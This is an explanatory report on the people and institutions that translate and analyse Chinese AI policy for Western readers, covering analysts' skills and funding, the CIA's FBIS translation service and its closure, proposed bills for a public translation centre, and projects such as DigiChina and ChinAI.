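# Who produces Western analysis of Chinese AI: institutions, funding and Mandarin skills

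## Who assesses Chinese AI for Western readers, and what the work requires

Chinese companies, laboratories and ministries publish a great deal about artificial intelligence, much of it in Chinese and for Chinese readers. Officials, executives and journalists in the West mostly learn of it through China-AI analysts, who find the material, translate it and explain what it means. These analysts assess Chinese AI policy, companies, research or military use for readers outside China. They work in universities, think tanks, consultancies, government offices and, more recently, AI companies.

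Most of what they publish is open-source analysis, which relies on publicly available material rather than secret intelligence. The term is unrelated to open-source software or open-source AI. Public material can reveal a lot. *Tracking the DF Express* (Ji, 2025), a guide to studying China's nuclear forces, describes how outsiders used Chinese-language writings, footage, interviews and commercial satellite images to detect the construction of 119 missile silos. AI analysts use similar sources, as well as job adverts and counts of model downloads.

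### Four kinds of claim

Assessments of Chinese AI usually concern how good a model is, what the state intends, how much computing power Chinese developers have, or how the armed forces use AI. These topics involve such different evidence that an analyst who is good at one may be of little use on another.

Model quality is the easiest to check. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Testers need computers and engineers but, for most tests, no Chinese. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited that rating in a report on Chinese models, published jointly with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 20 November 2026.

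Outsiders cannot observe the party's deliberations, so they have to infer its intent from open evidence. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* sorts that evidence into documents, the military, economic and diplomatic resources that China has built up, and the record of its past behaviour, each with its own problems. Documents are the easiest to quote. China's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject, according to Lin (2026) in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Briefers in 2026 were still relying on the source of that target, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which China's State Council, its cabinet, had issued nearly nine years earlier, in July 2017.

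Analysts have to estimate Chinese AI companies' computing power from indirect evidence. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines adverts from six Chinese AI companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, so it evidently still used Nvidia hardware to run them. Another ByteDance advert gave priority to people who knew the Chinese chip lines Ascend and Cambricon. The adverts did not show how many chips of each sort the company had. The researchers' best guess was that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely use them for the first, most expensive stage of training large ones.

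Military use is the hardest of the four. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a US national-security website, described a community of analysts inferring Chinese strategy from badly outdated doctrinal texts, because newer articles in the journals and newspapers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are either vague about wartime use or full of political jargon. *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, published on the same site in 2015, had already warned that English translations of PLA jargon often confused foreign readers.

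### From a Chinese text to an official's desk

The House report also makes a claim about intent. The fourth of its five findings is that Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese technology. In their foreword, the two chairmen quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at "a state academy" who described a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Someone had to translate those passages from Chinese. The chairmen do not identify the translator where they quote the passages, but the work involves much the same steps for any claim of this kind.

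Analysts first have to find the relevant Chinese texts. State Council directives are easy to find, but scholars' proposals are scattered across hundreds of journals and social-media accounts, so an analyst has to know where to look. *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a six-page article in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Other proposals reach English readers because a translator chose them. In *China's AI Gambit*, the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan argued that exported models and the standards that travel with them could give China the kind of power that internet protocols gave the United States. The translation project Sinification put his article into English, and the newsletter ChinaTalk ran it.

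The next step is to read the text closely, because small differences in wording matter. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but only the White House added that it rested on "fairness and reciprocity". Seth (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China watchers turned to the Chinese wording to work out what Beijing had agreed to. The academy researchers' term "stickiness" needs the same care, because in both Chinese and English it is ordinary business jargon for customers who keep coming back. Without the surrounding Chinese sentences, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers were describing a way to trap customers or an ordinary sales plan.

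The next question is who wrote a text and whether anyone in power has to listen to them. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* identifies "judging authoritativeness" as the common thread between China-watching in Mao's day and now. Journalists in a hurry tend to skip this step. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives the example of a *Guardian* headline that had "state media" calling for China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market subsidiary of the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. The two quotations in the House claim also differ in authority. The State Council gives orders to ministries, while researchers at an academy give advice, and Long and colleagues labelled theirs as such with a Chinese title ending in *jianyi*, "suggestions". In the chairmen's foreword,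 the aim of influence comes from the State Council, but the talk of binding customers comes from the researchers. Together, the quotations are therefore weaker evidence of a state plan to create dependence than they appear to be when placed side by side.

An analyst should also check the claim against the technology and the money. The Berlin research institute MERICS found that Chinese state support goes mainly to chips and to the software frameworks for building models, with much less direct support for the models themselves. The House chairmen, by contrast, wrote that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power support the leading developers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because subsidised computing power helps whoever trains a model on it, but they suggest different degrees of state direction. Adoption is also hard to measure, because users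 can run an open model on their own machines and no central source records it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and its DigiChina project, therefore relies on download counts and the number of derivative models. Anyone who knows how open-weight models work will also ask what "binding" can mean when the customer already holds the model file. The chairmen answered that replacing a model can take months, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

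Analysts who write for officials have to explain both the technology and its implications for policy. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper for Congress by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, examines the evidence on Chinese open models. It argues that open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can use them to generate valuable industrial data even if US export controls keep the best chips out of China. The paper also includes a box of definitions for readers new to terms such as "artificial general intelligence".

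The last stage is the briefing. The commission held a public hearing on China's data strategy on 30 April and published the transcript as *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). One witness was a consultant and former FBI supervisory special agent. In November the commission included a chapter on the subject in its annual report. Over seven months, the House committees held closed-door roundtables with agencies, companies and academics, received classified briefings, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. By this stage, only four or five translated words of a Chinese article may remain, and few of the participants will have seen the original.

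### Three skills that few people combine

Analysts of Chinese AI need to read Chinese fast enough to skim many documents for the one that matters, and know the vocabulary well enough to notice when an official phrase has changed. They need enough technical knowledge of AI to tell a real advance from publicity. They also need to understand the party-state, the interlocking Communist Party and government bodies that run China, including which bodies can issue orders, which compete with one another, and which only comment.

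Employers seldom insist on all three. In October 2023 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, advertised for a China researcher. It described Mandarin as "preferred, but not obligatory" but required a security clearance. The consultancy China Policy, in its *analyst positions*, wanted "a close reader" who could pick out the key debates and institutions in Chinese technology policy and translate the material. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, stressed technical skill in its advert for a *Frontier AI Research Lead*, who had to be comfortable interpreting machine-learning research.

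The AI company Anthropic came closer to asking for everything. Its advert for a *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy*, who would track foreign AI development and brief US officials, offered $265,000 to $295,000 a year and asked for at least seven years' experience. Anthropic wanted a strong command of Mandarin-language research methods but described the ability to read Mandarin as "a strong plus". In another version, now closed, it asked for strong Mandarin outright, with "reading ability most critical". It is unclear which wording came first. If the stricter one did, the company may have found too few candidates who met it, though that is a guess. In both versions, familiarity with the technical basics of language models was only an advantage.

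The shortage exists partly because each skill takes years to learn, and a student who spends four years on Chinese cannot spend them on machine learning. Knowledge of the party-state used to come from long stays in the country. Chen (2026), in *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*, described American scholars of the reform era who spent months or years interviewing local officials and searching archives. Such access has since narrowed. Experience in China can also count against candidates for government work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *China-related AI safety and governance*, passed on a warning from Helen Toner of CSET that a long period in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much this harms a career, and noted that the Boren Awards, a US government scholarship programme, list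 China among their preferred destinations.

How much an analyst needs Chinese depends on the question. Many Chinese laboratories publish their technical papers in English, so an analyst can understand and test a model without reading Chinese. Policy texts, interviews with founders and the trade press are mostly in Chinese. Job adverts fall somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues found one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that contained enough English for anyone to get the gist. But when they compared how much experience employers required (an average of 1.6 years at the Chinese companies and 5.5 at the American ones), they used the Chinese text wherever both languages gave a figure. An analyst who reads only English can do respectable work on models and some on chips, but has to trust someone else's reading of what the state intends.

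### Producers and payers

Seth called the American side of this work a "disjointed network" of government programmes, think tanks and independent researchers. With the commercial players added, the producers fall into seven groups:

- University centres publish policy research under an academic roof. Stanford HAI is one, CSET another.
- Think tanks do similar work outside the universities, usually closer to officials. An example is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *China AI Initiative*, whose staff use Chinese-language sources and fieldwork.
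- Translation projects, such as Sinification, put Chinese texts into English and add notes on who wrote them.
- Newsletters, such as ChinaTalk, mix translation, interviews and comment, and come out faster than any think tank.
- Government offices write for their own masters. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, and the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's AI industry from chips to models.
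- Commercial intelligence firms sell analysis to clients and give some of it away. The authors of Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a note of 2 December, compared what would follow from trading away US controls on chips and from enforcing them strictly.
- AI companies, such as Anthropic, hire analysts of their own, partly to inform their strategy and partly to brief governments.

The borders are loose. ChinaTalk prints Sinification's translations, and Epoch AI published its study of job adverts as a newsletter.

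Four kinds of funders support this work. Governments pay their own staff and commission outside research, often from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that does research mainly for the US government. Foundations, such as the US funder Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), make grants. Companies buy research or employ the researchers. Subscribers pay for newsletters and for memberships to sites such as War on the Rocks. Many producers have several funders at once. RAND, for example, lists defence bodies, US allies and foundations among its clients.

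The terms of funding matter as well as its source. Recipients can spend unrestricted funding on any work they choose, but a project grant pays for agreed outputs, so the funder has a say in the question before the research begins.

Officials can influence which questions analysts study even when they don't fund the work. Policy demand means the questions that officials and legislators want answered, as shown by what they commission, cite and invite testimony on. Sometimes the law sets these questions. Congress told the commission to study how trade with China affects US national security, and its staff approach AI from that angle. More often, analysts anticipate what their readers will ask. In a footnote to their study, Wu and colleagues guessed that readers in Washington would want to know how much computing power Chinese start-ups were renting abroad, since such rentals are a loophole in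 US export controls. They apologised that the job adverts contained no information about it.

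## US government translation for the public, 1941 to 2026

For almost forty years, anyone who paid for a subscription could read many of the same translations of Chinese newspapers and broadcasts as US officials. The translations came from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), a branch of the CIA with origins in the Second World War. The CIA stopped providing them to the public at the end of 2013, three and a half years before the AIDP appeared. When Chinese AI policy became a serious subject in Washington, people outside government who couldn't read Chinese had to rely on translations by universities, think tanks and private projects.

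### How FBIS worked

FBIS grew out of a listening post at Princeton University, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded from 1939. In February 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told the Treasury to provide $150,000 for recording, translating and analysing foreign shortwave broadcasts, at first mainly Axis propaganda aimed at American listeners. According to the service's first analytical report, dated the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Tokyo radio had become more hostile and no longer made appeals for peace (quoted in Leetaru 2010, *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008*). After the war the service passed to the Army and then, in 1947, to the newly founded CIA. In 1967 it began covering the foreign press as well.

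Riddel (1992), the deputy director of FBIS, described the service's daily routine to a conference on open-source intelligence. The service had 19 field offices abroad, which operated openly with the host government's consent and were usually attached to an American embassy, consulate or military command. Local native speakers listened to broadcasts, scanned the press and wrote summaries, and American officers used these to choose which items to translate in full. At headquarters in Reston, Virginia, linguists went through more than 3,000 newspapers and periodicals in nearly 60 languages. They sent their choices to about 700 freelance translators across the United States, or translated urgent items in-house.

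FBIS could not afford to translate everything it monitored, so its officers picked items that met the intelligence agencies' stated requirements. Outside subscribers, whatever their own interests, received that selection minus the items withheld for copyright reasons. This is an early case in which Chinese texts reached English readers based on the needs of policymakers.

The service also employed analysts who tracked changes in official wording. According to Riddel, they anticipated China's invasion of Vietnam in February 1979 by showing that Beijing had almost never used the language of its latest warnings unless it went on to use force, as it had against India in 1962. Riddel was advertising his own organisation's successes and did not mention how many of its warnings proved wrong. Analysts of Chinese AI policy use the same method when they compare this year's directive with last year's.

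FBIS cabled its translations to nearly 700 embassies, military commands and government offices. The printed Daily Reports went to about 12,000 addresses, including federal depository libraries, which keep government publications for public use. From 1974 the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), part of the Commerce Department, sold them to the public. Officials always saw more than subscribers did. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a Washington research and advocacy group, explained that FBIS and its successor ignored copyright within government, but NTIS could, with some exceptions, distribute only material whose publishers had signed a royalty agreement. FBIS also withheld most of its own analysis from the public for six months.

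Admiral William Studeman, then a senior intelligence official, said in a speech preserved by the Federation of American Scientists that FBIS translated 200 million words in the 1992 fiscal year. Leetaru counted 4.39 million reports on the CDs that FBIS sent to libraries covering November 1992 to June 2004, or nearly 400,000 a year. Under a long-standing agreement with BBC Monitoring, its British counterpart, FBIS covered East Asia for both services.

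Only 2.8% of the reports on the CDs were translated from Chinese, although sources in China supplied 10.6% of them, more than any country except Russia. Even if every Chinese-language item came from the mainland, about three-quarters of the reports from China must have been in another language. Most were presumably in English, since the official news agency Xinhua, which publishes a large English service, supplied more than 40% of the Chinese total. Chinese officials write such copy partly for foreigners, so it is a poor guide to what they tell each other. The reports also included little on technology. Of those that FBIS editors labelled by topic between 1999 and 2004, 45% were about domestic politics and 17% about military affairs, but only 2.4% were labelled "technology". An FBIS revived on the old pattern would have missed much of what an AI analyst needs.

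The CIA kept the FBIS budget secret, and the figures that leaked out conflict. In January 1997 the *Los Angeles Times*, in an article excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, reported that supporters put spending on FBIS at about $18 million a year. A few weeks earlier, another article on the federation's site, citing London's *Telegraph*, had given $18 million as the amount that proposed cuts would save. Sick wrote in *FBIS Alert*, a message to fellow scholars, that the cuts would remove about 20% of the staff and 38% of the non-staff budget. If cuts on that scale saved $18 million, FBIS cost between $47 million and $90 million a year. That range is easier to believe than $18 million, because the British government gave BBC Monitoring about $29 million in 1994–95, and Leetaru found that FBIS put out two and a half times as many reports.

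### How public access ended

Public access narrowed well before it ended. NTIS launched an online subscription service, World News Connection, in 1995, and the printed Daily Reports stopped the following year. When news of proposed cuts to FBIS spread in late 1996, scholars campaigned to save it. In February 1997 a CIA spokeswoman promised to keep "virtually 100 percent" of FBIS's coverage (Barr 1997, *Monitoring Service Spared in Latest Cuts*, *Washington Post*). FBIS then more than doubled its monthly output in five years. Distribution of CDs to libraries ended in June 2004, which left World News Connection as the public's main source of new translations.

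After an intelligence reform law passed in 2004, FBIS became the Open Source Center. The CIA managed the centre for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all US intelligence agencies. By 2006, according to a report Leetaru cites, the centre's staff had doubled and it was translating more than 30 million words a month into English. The public saw little of this growth. In May 2008 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2008) noticed a warning on the centre's password-protected website that users must not pass its content to the public, although none of it was classified.

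The Open Source Center ended public access to its translations on 31 December 2013, when it cut off its feed to World News Connection, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014). The Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024) entry gives the same date. Some writers date the closure to 2015, probably because the CIA renamed the centre the Open Source Enterprise on 1 October that year and moved it into a new Directorate of Digital Innovation. A spokesman said the CIA had no plans to resume regular publication, according to the Federation's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015). The government went on translating for its own staff throughout.

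A CIA spokesman explained the decision in 2013 by saying that the feed was outdated and too expensive to modernise, and that anyone could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. The Federation replied that supplying the public cost almost nothing extra, since the Open Source Center was making the translations anyway. Both may have been right about cost, because sending out finished files is cheap but rebuilding an old distribution system is expensive. The Federation accepted that the service was a burden for NTIS, whose staff had to negotiate contracts with many foreign publishers, but pointed out that they had already done most of that work.

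The National Coalition for History and sixteen other organisations asked the Director of National Intelligence to save World News Connection in December 2013. The American Library Association followed in January 2014 with a letter that called the service a staple for researchers (reproduced on the website Free Government Information, 2014). Neither appeal worked, though BBC Monitoring still sold a similar service.

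### Two bills and a recommendation

Members of Congress have twice proposed a replacement. The Democrats Joaquin Castro and Bill Keating and the Republicans Mike Gallagher, Brian Fitzpatrick and Young Kim introduced the first bill, the *Open Translation and Analysis Center Authorization Act*, on 28 July 2021. An aide told Reuters that the aim was essentially to recreate FBIS for China at least, and for other countries if money allowed (*US congressmen reach back into Cold War armory to respond to China*, The Business Standard). Castro and Gallagher proposed a center of very similar design in the *Open Translation Center Act of 2024* in April 2024, with Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, as their partner in the Senate.

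| | 2021 bill | 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | FFRDC, with the State Department as main sponsor | FFRDC, with the State Department as main sponsor |
| Control | No separate board | Five-member board, independent of government |
| Countries | China, plus any that the Secretary of State adds | China, plus any that the board adds after consulting the Secretary of State |
| Public website | All analyses, and translations as far as practicable, under an open licence | All analyses, and translations unless copyright rules them out |
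| Training | Analysts and linguists | Analysts and linguists |
| Proposed funding | $85 million for fiscal 2022, then $80 million a year to 2026 | $85 million for fiscal 2024, then $80 million a year to 2028 |

Reuters gave the 2021 figure as $80 million a year, but the bill includes the extra $5 million at the start. Either plan would have come to $405 million over five years. These sums were authorisations, which set a ceiling, and Congress would still have had to approve the money separately.

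Under both bills, staff would have not only translated documents but also written biographical sketches of leaders, described how political bodies and companies work, defined important phrases and tracked policy changes over time. The centre would have had to check each translation for accuracy before putting it online. The listed sources included official journals, social-media posts and documents from state-owned businesses. Private companies, which build many of China's leading AI models, were not listed separately, though the category "other information" could have covered them.

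The biggest change between the 2021 and 2024 bills was to the copyright rules. The 2021 bill would have treated documents from foreign governments, the Chinese Communist Party and organisations that must register with the State Department as foreign missions like works of the US government, which have no copyright in the United States. Where copyright still blocked publication, officials, congressional staff, government contractors and grant holders could have read the full text on a private website, and the public would have had a summary. The 2024 bill dropped the special copyright rule. The centre would have considered copyright when choosing what to translate and publish, and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, would have appointed one of the five board members. The Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence would have appointed two each, but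 serving officials could not have sat on the board.

The 2021 bill reached a House subcommittee on 4 August that year and went no further, according to LegiScan's *Comments* page. The 2024 bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on the day it was introduced, according to ProPublica's *H.R.7942* page. Gallagher left Congress later that month, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. There is no sign of a new version in 2025 or 2026, though a larger bill could contain a similar provision that has gone unnoticed. Most bills die in committee whatever their merits, so these failures are little evidence of hostility.

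Between the two bills, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also recommended a federally funded centre to translate important open-source material from China and keep it in a public collection. The recommendation appeared in its *2022 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 15 November 2022. Tanner Greer and Matt Ellison write in The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers* that the proposal came first on the commission's list of recommendations. The commission had previously asked Congress to open the CIA's translations to all analysts, and Congress had not acted on that either.

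### Partial substitutes

Greer and Ellison had a reason to stress the delay, since they were announcing a private alternative. Their Center for Strategic Translation, with Greer as director, released its first texts in November 2022. It finds Chinese documents of strategic or historical importance, from official speeches to essays by intellectuals with links to the party, and publishes them free in Chinese and English. Each has an introductory essay and footnotes, and a separate glossary explains the history of party slogans.

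The two founders argued that without notes, English translations would be usable mainly by specialists who could already read the originals. The party often communicates in terse phrases that make sense only to someone who knows how its leaders have used them before. Readers can also use the parallel Chinese text to check a disputed word, such as the academy researchers' "stickiness".

FBIS gave its readers a daily stream of news and left most of the interpretation to them, while the Center for Strategic Translation selects documents and interprets them for the reader. Careful annotation takes time, so a small team can cover only a fraction of what is published. Readers also depend on the team's view of which texts are strategic, and AI policy is only one of many subjects it has to choose among.

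The armed forces also publish some translations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the Department of the Air Force, has a series called *In Their Own Words*, which includes English editions of Chinese military textbooks. For AI policy, however, the institute has used translations from DigiChina, a civilian project run at the time by Stanford University and the think tank New America. The series' technology policy page carries DigiChina's translation of the AIDP, China's main AI plan, reposted with permission. The institute described the plan as of particular interest to its readers. The page also links to about eight other DigiChina translations, including a Chinese expert group's principles for responsible AI and an industry alliance's draft pledge. In the same years, the CIA ran a large translation operation for officials only.

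CSET has since added many translations of its own, but neither it nor the Center for Strategic Translation set out to replace a daily news service. In 2024 the office of Senator Tammy Baldwin argued in *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research into China* that the only organisations with "significant funding" to translate open-source material were inside the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Baldwin was promoting a bill, and "significant funding" is vague. But even the smaller estimates of what FBIS cost in the 1990s would be a large budget for a translation project outside government.

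### Should the government translate for the public?

Supporters of a public translation service have usually argued first that it is useful to officials. Riddel said in 1992 that intelligence and policy staff wanted outside scholars to have FBIS material because those scholars then contributed to debates on subjects such as economic competitiveness. Gary Sick of Columbia University, who worked in the White House during the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis, wrote in 1999 that he had often found the translations more helpful than the classified papers on his desk.

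Another argument for public translation is that it helps train China specialists. Lyman Miller, who ran the China programme at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, warned in 1997 that the proposed cuts to FBIS would cripple his curriculum. He said that during the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when foreigners could learn little inside China, FBIS was at times almost the only reliable source for scholars and government agencies. Greer and Ellison thought that similar conditions had returned under Xi Jinping, with archives closed, officials refusing interviews and visits harder to arrange. They added that the government also needed open sources more, because Chinese security services had dismantled the CIA's network of agents in China in the early 2010s. If they are right, the CIA closed the public feed just as scholars and the government were coming to depend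 on such material.

A standard public collection of translations would also make claims easier to check. The House chairmen could have cited a translation of their Chinese quotations that anyone could compare with the original. None of the bills' sponsors made quite this argument, but easier checking may be the most useful thing a public service could offer on a subject as contested as AI.

Reuters, however, noted in 2021 that China now produces so much more media than it did during the Cold War that monitoring it systematically would be a huge and costly task. Much translated material was also already free online. The proposed $80 million a year is about a fifth of the $384 million that the US government spent on all open-source intelligence in the 2012 fiscal year, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. A new centre would inevitably repeat some work that the CIA already does.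 The CIA's point about machine translation has also grown much stronger since 2013, although readers still have to work out which documents matter and who has to obey them.

Some critics thought the government was competing unfairly with business. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Support of FBIS*, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, examined World News Connection in June 2000 and found that it harmed the private sector. Copyright is a related problem. Officials can read an unlicensed translation of a newspaper article behind a password, but if the government publishes one, the newspaper may complain and it becomes harder to defend American publishers abroad.

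Studeman warned in 1992 that once an intelligence agency puts its name on unclassified material, readers may trust it more than the original source deserves. Readers could easily mistake an official US translation of a Chinese professor's essay on AI for evidence of state policy, simply because the government had translated it. Good annotation would reduce this risk. Secrecy is a weaker objection. Published translations give some idea of what the agencies are looking for, but FBIS published its selections for four decades, and the CIA did not mention this danger when it explained the closure.

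Copyright is the best reason for keeping some translations inside the government, but it applies to newspapers and journals much more than to laws, plans and leaders' speeches. In 2011 the Federation of American Scientists proposed publishing every Open Source Center product that was unclassified and free of copyright, which would have been cheaper than either bill and needed no new institution. But the intelligence agencies would still have chosen the texts, and they have little reason to translate a paper on machine-learning methods that only an outside researcher wants to read. The 2024 bill would have required its centre to weigh the needs of journalists, academics and the general public as well as those of policymakers.

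## The first translators of Chinese AI policy, 2017 and 2018

China's State Council released the AIDP on 20 July 2017. Twelve days later, the think tank New America published a full English translation, with an email address for corrections. The text is now available as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The four translators were specialists with jobs elsewhere: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military.

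### The plan in English

In the plan, the State Council set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It wanted China's core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030, when China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". It also listed what the country lacked, including major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough leading researchers.

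The translators worked fast and left some inconsistencies. They translated *qunti zhineng*, one of the research priorities, as "swarm intelligence" early in the text and as "mass intelligence" in the chapter on tasks, presumably because different people translated the two passages. A reader who doesn't know Chinese could easily take these for two separate programmes. In October 2018 Webster changed "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation" to match the project's other work, and left the rest of the translation unchanged.

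New America later called this the first complete English translation. Another version, circulated as the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), includes a covering notice that the four translators left out. In the notice, the State Council tells provincial governments and all ministries to carry out the plan.

The four translators published a commentary on the same day, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), which offered three different readings of the plan. Creemers compared it to a list for Santa, with little on how to achieve the goals beyond spending money, and thought some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He also warned against dismissing the plan, since officials had spent real political capital on drafting it. Triolo and Webster thought the science ministry was using AI to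 stay relevant as its influence waned, and expected private companies to do most of the leading. Kania took the ambition most seriously. She thought the plan's detailed agenda and funding might let China overtake the United States, and drew attention to the military uses.

Researchers and teachers soon used New America's translation, *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) used it to argue that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Florida State University's computer science department posted it for a course in spring 2018. The China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted it, which gave military readers a copy.

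The 2030 target in the State Council's AI plan became a fixture of congressional briefings, but it is unclear how many people in Washington read further. According to 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream*, many Western observers concluded from the plan that their own countries needed to catch up with China. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher who translates Chinese writing on AI, made a similar complaint in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* in 2023. He said observers had assumed China was already a leader because it had made AI a priority, and prominent voices had called the plan a Sputnik moment. Yet the State Council's own list of China's weaknesses had been free to read in English since August 2017. More translation would not have helped much, because people who made this mistake had either not read the list or not believed it.

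### DigiChina

The AIDP was one of the first big documents that DigiChina translated. The project published its first work in July 2017. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster said that he and people at other universities, think tanks and consultancies had started working together informally, then asked New America to host the project. They wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to people who could not read them.

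Contributors usually shared the work on a text. For DigiChina's *Translation* of the industry ministry's three-year AI plan, issued in December 2017, Triolo and Kania translated and Webster edited. Specialists then wrote separate analyses of what a document meant, so readers could compare the interpretation with the text. By mid-2018, according to New America, 12 scholars from 10 organisations had contributed.

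In 2018 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a research effort and philanthropic fund run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave the project $250,000 to build a larger archive of documents. In *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, posted on the fund's website, its director, Hwang, wrote that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum", without access to what the Chinese government had published. Hwang also described the translators as volunteers and invited more people to join them.

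A year later, the volunteers could work quickly. Between 21 May and 18 June 2019, Chinese authorities issued five draft rules on cybersecurity and data. On 20 June, two days after the newest draft was issued, Tai and Webster (2019) reported in *DigiChina Digest* that DigiChina had translated all five, along with two new Chinese statements of AI principles.

In the same month, New America (2019) announced that it would run DigiChina jointly with Stanford. The think tank's cybersecurity director said the project needed a university partner to achieve its potential. The Ford Foundation (2020) provided $350,000 of core support for July 2020 to June 2022. Webster said this would "keep the lights on for two years", but that hiring more editors and researchers would depend on further fundraising. By then, more than 40 people had contributed to over 80 translations and analyses. All new work has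 appeared on Stanford's site since March 2021, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021).

DigiChina's output has since become sparse. Its newsletter had six issues in 2023, two in 2024 and four in 2025, according to the newsletter's archive and, for later issues, the *DigiChina Update* entry in Reletter's newsletter directory. A newsletter is only a rough guide to a project's work, but in June 2026 the newest item on DigiChina's home page was still the December 2025 brief on open-weight models, written with Stanford HAI. The project has not closed. In July 2026 it published a *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with comments from five specialists. One of them adapted hers from her own consultancy's newsletter.

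DigiChina now also relies on others for some translations. When Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, DigiChina's *Forum* used an English version by CSET, which had its own translation staff. Webster added notes where the wording was open to dispute. For example, CSET translated Xi as calling for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", but the first word, *anquan*, can also mean "secure". DigiChina's translators had chosen "safe" in the AIDP and "secure" in a 2018 text. A reader worried about AI systems escaping human control will interpret the two words differently. CSET (2025) in turn referred its readers to DigiChina's translation of the only earlier Politburo session on AI, in October 2018.

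Ford is still the main funder that DigiChina names. The Ford Foundation (2024) gave Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) $485,000 for work on advanced technology in China from September 2024 to August 2026. CISAC's *Graham Webster* page places DigiChina at that centre, but Ford's grant record does not mention the project, so DigiChina's share of the grant is unknown.

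### From an internship to ChinAI

Jeffrey Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three. His parents sent him to three hours of Chinese lessons every weekend, and he later earned a degree in Chinese at the University of Iowa. He was studying international relations at Oxford when the university's new Centre for the Governance of AI advertised for interns. He recalled in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that the listed qualifications included "Chinese language expertise preferred".

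The centre assigned him a report on China's AI development. While researching it, he found a 500-page book on the country's AI strategy that few Western analysts had used, by the technology company Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry. He translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues. They liked the emails, so he made them weekly, and in 2018 they grew into the ChinAI newsletter. Most issues present a Chinese article, blog post or government paper, usually translated in full, with his comments.

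ChinAI has kept up its pace far better than DigiChina. It had reached 48 issues by April 2019, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), and issue 361 came out in June 2026. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, describes the translations as "(sometimes) weekly". Everyone gets the same content free, and those who can afford it pay a voluntary subscription. According to Reletter's *ChinAI Newsletter* entry, it has hundreds of paying readers.

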